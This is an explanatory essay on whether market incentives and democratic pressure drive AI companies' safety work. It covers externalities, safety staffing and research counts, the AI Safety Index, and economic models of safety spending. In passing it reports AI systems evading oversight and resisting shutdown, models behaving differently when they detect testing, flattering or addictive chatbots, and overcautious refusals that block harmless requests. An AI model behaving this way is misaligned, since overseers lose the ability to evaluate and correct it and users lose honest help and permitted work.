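# Market incentives and democratic pressure as drivers of AI safety work

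## What is AI safety work, and what could make a company do it?

AI safety work is research and engineering meant to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It includes filters that catch a model's bad answers, tests of what a new model can do, defences against misuse, and research on keeping very capable systems under human control. Much of this work falls to developers, the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some falls to deployers, which build products or services on a developer's model. A company needs a reason to do safety work because it takes staff, computing power and time that the company could otherwise spend on making its products more capable or releasing them sooner.

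A company's reasons to do safety work can come from the market or from the public. Market incentives affect its revenue, costs or share price, as when customers leave or a court orders damages. Democratic pressure starts with the public and reaches companies through campaigns, elections, laws, regulators or public spending. People who write about AI policy disagree about how much safety work the market alone will produce, and much of their disagreement comes from having different kinds of safety work in mind.

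### Who gains from safety work

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* separates assessing risks from building trustworthy systems, which means specifying what a system is for, designing it and verifying that it works as specified. In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) introduced, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sorted the field by danger, from chemical and biological weapons to child safety and election misinformation. Sorting the work by who benefits is more useful for finding out who will pay for it.

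Sometimes the customer gains from safety work. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a traveller could buy a ticket first and claim the reduction within 90 days, which the airline's policy page ruled out. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, failed to get a refund and went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for its chatbot's information, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The error had hurt a paying customer, who noticed it and complained, and a year before the ruling Air Canada replied that it had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

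Safeguards against misuse mostly protect people who are not the developer's customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the evidence, prepared for governments with help from more than 100 experts. It reports that several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards do nothing for a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet, and they slightly inconvenience a biology student whose harmless question is blocked.

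Published alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems behave as people intend, helps every developer, including those that didn't pay for it. Anthropic, for instance, developed Constitutional AI, which trains a model to judge and revise its own answers against a written list of principles. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that other AI companies have since adopted aspects of the method.

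Everyone gains from preventing loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, this could happen if systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. Experts differ widely on how likely it is. The victims would include a developer's own staff, owners and customers, but also its competitors, people who have never used AI, and people not yet born.

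### A developer that bears a tenth of the harm

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. The buyer and seller have no reason to count it when they agree on a price. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Such a fault endangers pedestrians who never chose to buy or ride in the car, as well as the people inside it.

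An example with invented figures shows how this affects a safety budget. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could fail in a way that causes $1,000 million of harm. The developer would bear a tenth of that, $100 million, in lost sales, refunds and damages, and other people would bear the rest. The developer can choose among four levels of testing, each of which lowers the chance of the failure. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its chance, and all sums are in millions of dollars.

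| Testing | Cost | Chance of failure | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's share of it | Cost plus developer's share | Cost plus harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Basic | 3 | 5% | 50 | 5 | **8** | 53 |
| Thorough | 13 | 2% | 20 | 2 | 15 | **33** |
| Exhaustive | 43 | 1% | 10 | 1 | 44 | 53 |

A developer that counts only its own costs chooses basic testing, at a total cost to itself of $8 million. Thorough testing is best for everyone taken together. Moving from basic to thorough testing costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm, but only $3 million of that saving goes to the developer. The developer therefore underinvests by $10 million relative to what is best for everyone, though not relative to what is best for its shareholders, so a claim of underinvestment needs to specify the group. Exhaustive testing is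 more than is best for everyone, because it costs another $30 million and prevents only $10 million more of harm.

Several things could close the gap. If the developer bore more than a third of the harm, thorough testing would pay for itself. A law could require thorough testing, or a government could contribute a little over $7 million towards the extra $10 million. Askell and colleagues recount that Microsoft, which sells facial recognition, called for regulation that would require companies to invest in safeguards against abuse of the technology. Its reason was that, without legal liability or a rule against the abuse, those safeguards may cost a company more than they bring in.

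The developer's one-tenth share of the harm can easily shrink, because part of it depends on customers being able to tell a safer model from a more dangerous one. If they can't, they will not pay more for the safer one, and spending on safety raises the developer's costs without raising its revenue. In the example, even basic testing costs the developer more than it saves once the developer's share of the harm falls below 6%.

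The safety of an AI model is hard to judge. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests, so a buyer comparing scores would have missed the problem. Developers know more than their customers because they see the training data and internal test results. But even their tests before release have become less reliable, because some models now detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

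### Safety as a public good

A further difficulty for alignment research concerns public goods, which anyone can use once they exist and which one person's use does not diminish. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with three other kinds of good. Oil is a private good because one user's consumption leaves less for others and its owner can keep them from using it. Fish in the open ocean are a common good because each catch leaves fewer, but nobody can keep others from fishing. A satellite network is a club good because it can serve one more user at no loss to the rest, but its operator can shut people out. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are public goods, and nobody can withhold them from a country that did not contribute.

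Markets tend to undersupply such goods because whoever provides them pays the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit, while others can wait and benefit for free. Research in general is somewhat like this. Brookings' *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* notes that early inventors make later breakthroughs possible without capturing the profit from them.

The "public good" label fits some kinds of safety work better than others. A developer can keep an alignment method secret, which makes the method closer to a club good, but others still benefit from the lower risk of catastrophe when the developer uses it. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety advances also make systems more capable, so a developer or state that publishes them may spread abilities it would rather contain. They also warn that calling safety a shared responsibility must not excuse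 the leading developers and states from their own obligations.

Public goods theory allows for an exception, the "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a good to provide it whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to great powers. It might also apply to a very large developer, if a disaster at any company would reduce sales and prompt regulation across the whole industry. But the developer would still spend only as much on safety as served its own interests.

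Governments face the same problem. Voters in one country receive only part of the benefit of a safer world but pay the full cost of their own government's spending on it. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh argued that existing institutions are likely to underinvest in reducing the risk of human extinction, partly because this work is a global public good and partly because much of the loss would fall on future generations, who have no vote. So even a government that followed its voters' wishes could spend less than would be best for humanity.

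### The market-failure case and the reply to it

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is a system that lets people create intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the cost of developing the product does not include. They add that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. They also write that it remains unclear whether existing liability law suits AI, since developers, deployers and users share responsibility for what a system does.

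The passage says only that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch and that companies "may not" have enough incentive. It gives a mechanism and an example but doesn't estimate how much safety work goes undone. It also doesn't show that governments would do better. The same authors point out that capabilities improve from month to month while major legislation takes years, and that firms can move to countries with looser rules.

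There is a long tradition in law and economics of arguing against this, which Askell and colleagues summarise before they criticise it. If a company knows how safe its product is, and customers can find out before they buy or by watching what goes wrong, customers will pay less for a dangerous product or refuse it. A dangerous release also damages the company's reputation. A firm that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years will take those future losses into account today. OpenAI gave the example of a car, which people would not pay much for if its brakes did not work. Kazim (2024), a company co-founder, went furthest, arguing that reputation and market forces are already securing safe AI because customers will not forgive a firm that puts them or their data at risk.

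Daniela Amodei made a version of this argument from the seller's side. She told her Stanford audience that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which do not want a model that makes things up or produces harmful answers. Until "pretty recently" she saw no conflict between safety and sales. She now sees a tension over timing, because Anthropic held back a model with strong hacking abilities that customers wanted while it worked on making the model safer to use. Her brother has been less optimistic. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reports his admission that the company struggles to balance safety against commercial pressure.

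The repeat-customer argument is convincing for the refund chatbot. It has some force for misuse, because a scandal involving a stranger can still frighten customers away. It has little force for published research, because competitors benefit without paying. The argument applies only partly to loss of control. Askell and colleagues observe that a harm wide enough to reach the company and its customers is no longer wholly an externality, so a developer has a selfish reason to prevent it. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. An article in Lawfare cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion that caused a disaster on that scale would bear at most a sixteenth of the damage, and customers might have no later chance to punish it by buying elsewhere.

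### How each kind of pressure reaches a company

The most direct market incentive is sales. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has helped it win large corporate customers. Reputation works more slowly and also affects people who are not customers yet. Investors can refuse to fund a company whose risks alarm them, though those who want a quick return may discourage safety work. Employees can leave a company they consider careless, and candidates can decline to join it. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic's safety mission helps it recruit and that OpenAI has lost a great deal of talent to Anthropic. Lawsuits make a company pay for harm after it has happened, and an insurer that covers such claims can charge a careless company more.

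Public opinion, by contrast, doesn't affect a company until somebody acts on it. Campaigners can organise it, candidates can run on it, and legislators can then write it into law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, place duties on developers, though a separate Lawfare article notes that both reserve some provisions for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Regulators and other officials apply the rules, sometimes very quickly. Stratechery recounts that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models because of a security concern, and that Anthropic, which thought the concern overblown, complied by switching the models off for every customer. Officials who give such orders answer to voters, but the orders can be only distantly connected to anything the public asked for. Public money is the remaining route,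 through research grants, tax credits and government purchases.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, has features of both market incentives and democratic pressure. Legislatures and courts create it, and voters can strengthen or weaken it through the people they elect. But it works through profit, because a company that expects to pay for harm decides for itself what to test and how much to spend on prevention. Askell and colleagues treat market forces, liability law and regulation as three separate sources of incentive. With only two categories, liability belongs with the market, because private claimants bring the suits and the sum at stake depends on the harm. A regulator's fine also reduces profit, but it punishes a company for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone got hurt, so it belongs with democratic pressure. Tax credits and government purchases belong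 there too, since officials decide how to spend the public's money, even though AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends them because they appeal to a company's profit motive and so meet less resistance than mandates do.

Some safety work needs neither market incentives nor democratic pressure, because many people who work at companies would rather not hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues analyze the purely profit-driven company as a worst case, and they worry that describing companies this way could help make it true. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is acting from conviction or self-interest. Stratechery, for example, describes Anthropic as sincerely believing in its safety mission and says its safety decisions keep turning out to be good for business.

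## How much safety work is done, and what kind?

Developers disclose little about the size of their safety effort. In April 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute sent nine AI companies a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), asking among other things how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety research teams. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without saying how large they were. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the amount of safety work, chiefly from the staff they can identify and the papers that companies publish.

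### Safety staff

In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. These figures are taken from Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, which puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three.

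Mentat also complains that the tally never defines a safety role. Alignment research, policy work and the removal of abusive content are different jobs, and a count of all three will be much larger than a count of alignment researchers alone. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts only teams that work on technical safety full-time. Using published research agendas and outputs, it estimates about 620 full-time posts across the whole field, including nonprofits and universities, with 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Hiring alone can hardly explain a rise from 15 to 200 at OpenAI within about a year, so most of the gap must come from what each count includes.

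Neither figure includes an engineer who spends one day a week on safety. The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, including those in sales and administration, so safety staff would make up a larger share of the researchers. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI would replace its head of safety with an executive in charge of both research and safety teams. Such a merger may make counting harder, because it could either spread safety work through the company or dilute it, and a headcount would not show which.

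### Published research

Safety has become a much larger part of published AI research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of the papers accepted by the conferences in its sample. *Brainrot* (2026), which looks at generative AI research at leading conferences, finds a higher share and slower growth, from about 9% in 2022 to about 12% in 2025.

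Part of the difference probably comes from how safety is defined. *Whose Safety?* counts research on AI ethics, such as work on biased outputs, separately, and it made up another 6.0% of papers in 2025. The two literatures hardly overlap. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by their vocabulary and found that 44.6% used only safety terms, 45.9% only ethics terms and 9.5% both. Since research on bias also aims to stop AI systems from harming people, leaving it out roughly halves the total.

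*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that safety made up 16% of generative AI papers from five companies and 12% of those from six American universities. It covered 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of the companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The study searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation", then used a language model to remove papers that were not about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. To calculate the percentages, the study divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

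In January 2026 one analyst tried to measure how the share of research devoted to safety was changing at individual developers. He gave a language model the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's research blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, and had it judge whether each was about safety. The share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen steadily at Anthropic, although the margins of error overlapped or nearly did.

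Readers soon found problems with the count. It had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its alignment research, and the analyst agreed that he would need to redo the count. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show how it divides its work on language models. The most damaging objection was that developers keep secret most of the research that makes their best models more capable, so a developer that publishes its safety work will seem to do little else.

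That objection also applies to the 16%, so the share of company research that goes to safety is probably lower than the published record suggests. The objection affects paper counts less than it affects shares. The Future of Life Institute lists company publications that could help avert large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic's entries rose from 7 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 20 in 2025, so its output on these risks grew while its safety share appeared to fall. Google DeepMind's entries went from 13 to 11 to 9 over the same years, and OpenAI's went from 2 to 12 to 9.

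### What companies study and what they neglect

Strauss and colleagues focused more on the subject of safety research than on its amount. They used a language model to sort safety papers into eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, privacy and security, and risks after release. Company research was concentrated in alignment and testing, which mostly concern a model before its release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Two language models classified only about 15 to 35% of the testing papers as dealing substantively with how systems behave in use, and the share was nearly the same for companies and universities.

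Alignment is the largest block of company safety research, but a developer indifferent to safety would have done some of this work anyway, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. The definition of alignment that Strauss and colleagues gave the language model includes making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", and they note that applied alignment research helped bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence.

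They then searched all the generative AI papers, not only the safety ones, for eight topics where they thought deployed systems posed high risks. The paper counts below are theirs, divided among institutions as before. The rates are based on their totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
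|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including false answers and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Together, these topics made up about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. None of the papers on persuasion and flattery dealt with addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. *Brainrot* similarly found that only 10 of some 18,000 papers at the leading conferences in 2025 concerned threats to users' minds, such as addiction and the loss of skills.

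Strauss and colleagues offer a commercial explanation. A company that runs a chatbot holds records of what the chatbot tells people, which may reveal bias, leaks of private data or manipulation. Publishing such findings could put off customers, attract regulators and help people who sue. The company therefore has a reason not to look, or not to publish, while outside researchers who would publish cannot get the data. As evidence that companies respond weakly to harm after release, they point to Character.ai, which faced lawsuits alleging that its addictive chatbots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Meta later loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its bots. They also blame a belief, common among safety researchers, that the greatest danger lies in the model itself and in future catastrophes.

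The commercial explanation accounts for only part of the pattern. Universities have no chatbot sales to protect, yet they neglect these topics almost as much. Lack of data or academic fashion could explain that. But the topics on which companies and universities differ suggest a commercial influence. Companies write about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, but about misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate. A false answer annoys the customer who paid for it, as happened with Air Canada's chatbot, whereas misinformation mostly harms people who are not customers. This evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on 24 papers on one side and 8 on the other.

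Papers also leave out much of the safety work that companies do. Only four in the sample dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies routinely apply to their products. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model, and their data lacked the main version of one of OpenAI's most cited alignment papers. So the study is better evidence of what companies tell other researchers than of how they spend their safety budgets.

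### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index rates companies on what outsiders can see them doing. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Existential safety means readiness for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Its four indicators cover a company's strategy, monitoring of the AI systems it uses internally, technical research and support for outside researchers.

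The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, test results, news reports and the survey. Seven reviewers, most of them professors, then graded companies in the areas they knew, using a fixed standard rather than comparing companies with one another. They could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

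| Company | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Papers on extreme risks, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | 40 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0 |

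The index's running text gives OpenAI a C+, but the C in its table fits the way the institute converted the other scores.

Even the leading companies left some safety work undone. None had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people do harm, on the model under review. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of their safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after broad use inside the company had begun, so the model could have behaved dangerously there before the testing was complete. The reviewers also criticised the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause development if a model became too dangerous.

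Mistral, the French developer, came last, although the European Union has gone further than other regions in regulating AI. This is weak evidence against regulation, because Mistral is the only European company in the index, and an American and a Chinese company also failed. European rules also apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, and the institute observes that Google DeepMind and four American developers published or updated safety frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. Still, having its headquarters in a heavily regulated region did not make Mistral publish a safety framework or answer a survey about its safety practices.

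The index depends heavily on disclosure, so a company that did careful work in private would score badly. The institute also admits that it cannot check whether companies' own reports are true. Some indicators reward political positions, such as endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely, and a reader who rejects that call would score the companies differently. The large gap between the top three companies and the bottom three would probably remain despite these objections, because it also appears in their published research, but the difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 is too small to mean much.

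### How much would be worth spending?

Counts and grades cannot show underinvestment without some idea of the right amount. Jones, a Stanford economist, tries to estimate that amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they judge safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, spreading the payment over that time comes to 5 to 10% of income a year.

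Those sums would be right only if money could remove the whole risk. To allow for that, Jones works out the point at which another dollar spent on reducing the risk does as much good as another dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of national income that goes to reducing the risk, then at the best level of spending:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

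Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first assumes a cautious value of 0.01. He sets the risk at 1% and values a life at $10 million, about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so the best share to spend is about 1.8% of GDP.

His full model lets effectiveness change with the amount spent. In the baseline case the risk is again 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

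| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

The increase from 1.8% to 15.8% comes mostly from treating spending as more effective. At the best level of spending in the baseline case, a 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by 0.275%, about 27 times the 0.01% in the rough calculation. Jones chose 0.01% because it seemed plausible. The model's 0.275% depends on his assumptions about how much of the risk spending can remove, and he did not estimate those from past safety research.

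To account for uncertainty, he ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending, which happens if the risk is very small or very hard to reduce. With the other baseline values unchanged, someone who thinks AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone could accept the whole model and still spend nothing, but only by ignoring future generations and every lesser harm.

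Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told him that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The publicly known sums are much smaller. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind's fund for outside safety researchers pays out $5 million to $15 million a year, and that OpenAI gave $7.5 million to an alignment fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, but some of that will go to health research. Government research budgets add to these sums.

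AI companies' spending on safety staff falls far short of $310 billion. If each of the 373 people in Olson's count cost $2 million a year, including computing power, the four companies would be spending about $750 million, or roughly 1/400 of that amount. Even if she missed nine out of every ten safety workers, the total would be only about 1/40. On Jones's assumptions, the United States therefore spends far less on AI safety than would be best for Americans alive today.

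The $310 billion is still not a usable budget for safety research. Divided among the 620 or so technical safety researchers in 2025, it would come to $500 million each. Much of the money would have to go on other ways of reducing the risk, such as defences against engineered viruses, or on training people who do not yet work on safety. The effectiveness of the first billion is also weak evidence of how effective the hundredth would be.

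## When does profit pay for safety?

AI companies voluntarily pay for some safety work because it also improves their products. Training from human feedback is the clearest example. A language model that has only learned to predict text is an unreliable assistant, and may answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore hire raters to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer the raters would prefer, and adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. If the raters mark down insults, invented legal advice and instructions for crimes, as well as answers that miss the point, the same spending makes the language model both safer and more useful.

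Even teaching a model when to refuse can help sales. When a model refuses a harmless request, the customer is no better off than if it couldn't do the task, so a model that mistakenly refuses less often is a better product.

Human feedback rewards answers that people like, including some bad ones. A rater who can't check a medical claim may prefer the answer that sounds more confident, and many people like answers that agree with them. Companies therefore have a financial incentive to correct the faults that raters and customers notice, but much less incentive to correct the others.

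### One developer and several deployers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) is a theoretical paper, with no company data, that works out how much safety training companies would buy if they cared only about profit. In its setup, one developer sells access to a language model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves the agencies money but sometimes causes an accident, such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which leads to a fine or damages the agency's reputation. The developer bears none of these losses directly. Both the developer and the deployers can make accidents rarer by paying for more training examples.

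The companies act in this order:

1. The developer chooses how much safety training to do. Its training helps every deployer.
2. The developer bargains with each deployer separately over the fee for access.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety training to add with its own data, which helps only that deployer.
4. The deployers choose how much to produce, and prices settle at the level where customers buy all of it.

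At each step the companies look ahead to the later ones. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

and its target for safety training, counting the developer's contribution as well as its own, is

*k*ₘ = (*βbA* / *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *c* | The deployer's cost per unit sold, accidents included |
| *a* | The part of that cost that remains however much safety training anyone does |
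| *b* | The size of the accident cost that training can reduce |
| *k* | The number of training examples the deployer adds |
| *n* | The number of training examples from the developer, counted from a baseline of 1 |
| *ρ* | How well the developer's examples carry over to the deployer's task, between 0 and 1 |
| *β* | How quickly accidents become rarer as examples accumulate |
| *λ* | The cost to the deployer of one more example |
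| *A* | How much the deployer's profit falls for each unit that *c* rises |

The target comes from comparing the cost of one more example with what it saves. With *K* examples in total, avoidable accidents reduce the deployer's profit by *Ab*/*K*^*β*. One more example reduces that loss by about *βAb*/*K*^(*β*+1), and the deployer stops buying when this saving falls to *λ*, the cost of one more example.

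Suppose, with invented figures, that *β* is 1, *Ab* is $1 million and an example costs $100. The target is the square root of 10,000, or 100 examples. The hundredth example saves the deployer about $101 and the next would save about $99, so the deployer stops at 100. If the developer's training is worth 30 of the deployer's own examples, the deployer buys only 70, and if it is worth more than 100, the deployer buys none.

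Under the formula, deployers buy more safety when accidents cost them more, when their profits depend more on costs, and when training is cheaper.

### Taking customers from a rival

Tsoy compares the deployers' target with two others. One would maximise industry profit, the combined profit of the developer and all the deployers. The other would maximise market welfare, which is industry profit plus what customers gain from their purchases. The results depend on the number of deployers and on *γ*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how interchangeable their products are. The table uses Tsoy's formulas with *β* at 1 and *γ* at 0.5, setting the target of each of two deployers at 100.

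| Number of deployers | Each deployer's target | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 8 | 72 | 39 | 71 |

With two deployers, the target is about 15% above the level that maximises industry profit and 13% below the level that maximises market welfare. With five, it is about 53% above the profit-maximising level and 3% below the welfare-maximising level. With eight or more, it exceeds both.

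Deployers invest in more safety training than is best for the industry as a whole because it helps them take business from one another. Suppose one deployer pays for training that lowers its costs by $100 at its current sales. It can now sell more, and its rivals cut back. Under Tsoy's formulas, the gains and losses then split as follows.

| | Two deployers | Five deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the deployer that pays | $107 | $117 |
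| Loss to its rivals together | $27 | $67 |
| Net gain to the industry | $80 | $50 |
| Gain to customers | $60 | $75 |
| Net gain in market welfare | $140 | $125 |

The deployer acts on its own gain and ignores its rivals' losses and its customers' benefits. With two deployers, the customers' benefits are much larger than the rival's loss, so the deployer buys less training than would be best for market welfare. With five deployers, the benefits and losses nearly cancel. The percentages are smaller than the dollar gaps because, when *β* is 1, the target rises only with the square root of the gain.

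In this example, each deployer's safety target falls by about 17% when the number of deployers rises from two to five, because each one sells less. A cut in cost per unit that would add $107 to a deployer's profit when there are two adds only about $73 when there are five. The industry's best level falls even faster, so each target ends up further above it.

### Why the developer may spend too little

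A developer's safety training can be very efficient, since one set of examples improves every deployer's product. The developer benefits only indirectly, through the higher fees deployers will pay for a safer model. But by the time they bargain over fees, the developer has already paid for the training, and each fee gives it only a share of the value the deployer gets. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

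Suppose four deployers each want the equivalent of 100 examples and pay $100 for each one they add. The developer's examples cost only $10 each, but they carry over imperfectly. With *ρ* at 0.5, 100 of them are worth 10 of a deployer's own, and 400 are worth 20. Going from 100 examples to 400 would cost the developer another $3,000. Each deployer could then buy 10 fewer examples, saving $1,000 each and $4,000 in total. The companies as a group would be $1,000 better off. But if bargaining splits the gains equally and deployers pay a flat subscription, the developer would recover only $2,000 of its $3,000, so it stops at 100 examples.

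The deployers would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but they don't make that payment when each bargains separately. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy might help make up the shortfall. Per-use fees make the shortfall worse because they raise the cost of each sale. A dollar of fees then reduces a deployer's profit by more than a dollar, so the developer can't get as much out of the bargain.

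In this example the developer's underinvestment makes safety more expensive but doesn't make accidents more common, because each deployer still tops up to 100 examples. Accidents can become more common when deployers rely entirely on the developer. Tsoy finds that they do so when there are enough of them, since the developer's return grows with the number it serves. Even then, the developer doesn't always spend too little. With flat fees, an equal split and the same *γ* as before, it would fall short of both benchmarks if it served two deployers. With five, it would exceed the level best for the industry but fall short of the level best for market welfare, because the fees partly reflect the business that deployers take from each other.

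### Harm that nobody in the market pays for

Tsoy's measure of market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, except where companies bear it through fines or lost business. This omission largely explains why the deployers' target looks so close to the best one. An appendix to the paper adds the missing harm. If training can prevent as much harm to customers as it saves deployers in accident costs, the target with five deployers is 28% below the best level, rather than 3% below. With eight deployers, it is 25% below, rather than slightly above.

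The same calculation applies to harm to bystanders if that harm grows with sales. If other people bear nine times as much avoidable harm as the deployers do, the target is about two-thirds below the best level with two, five or eight deployers. So competition among deployers can push safety training to roughly the right amount only if accidents hurt almost no one but the companies that cause them.

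Safety training can't prevent every accident, and by lowering a deployer's costs it increases sales, which spreads the harm that remains. Tsoy's appendix implies that if this harm is large enough, less safety training would be better because it would limit sales. A tax on sales would do this more directly.

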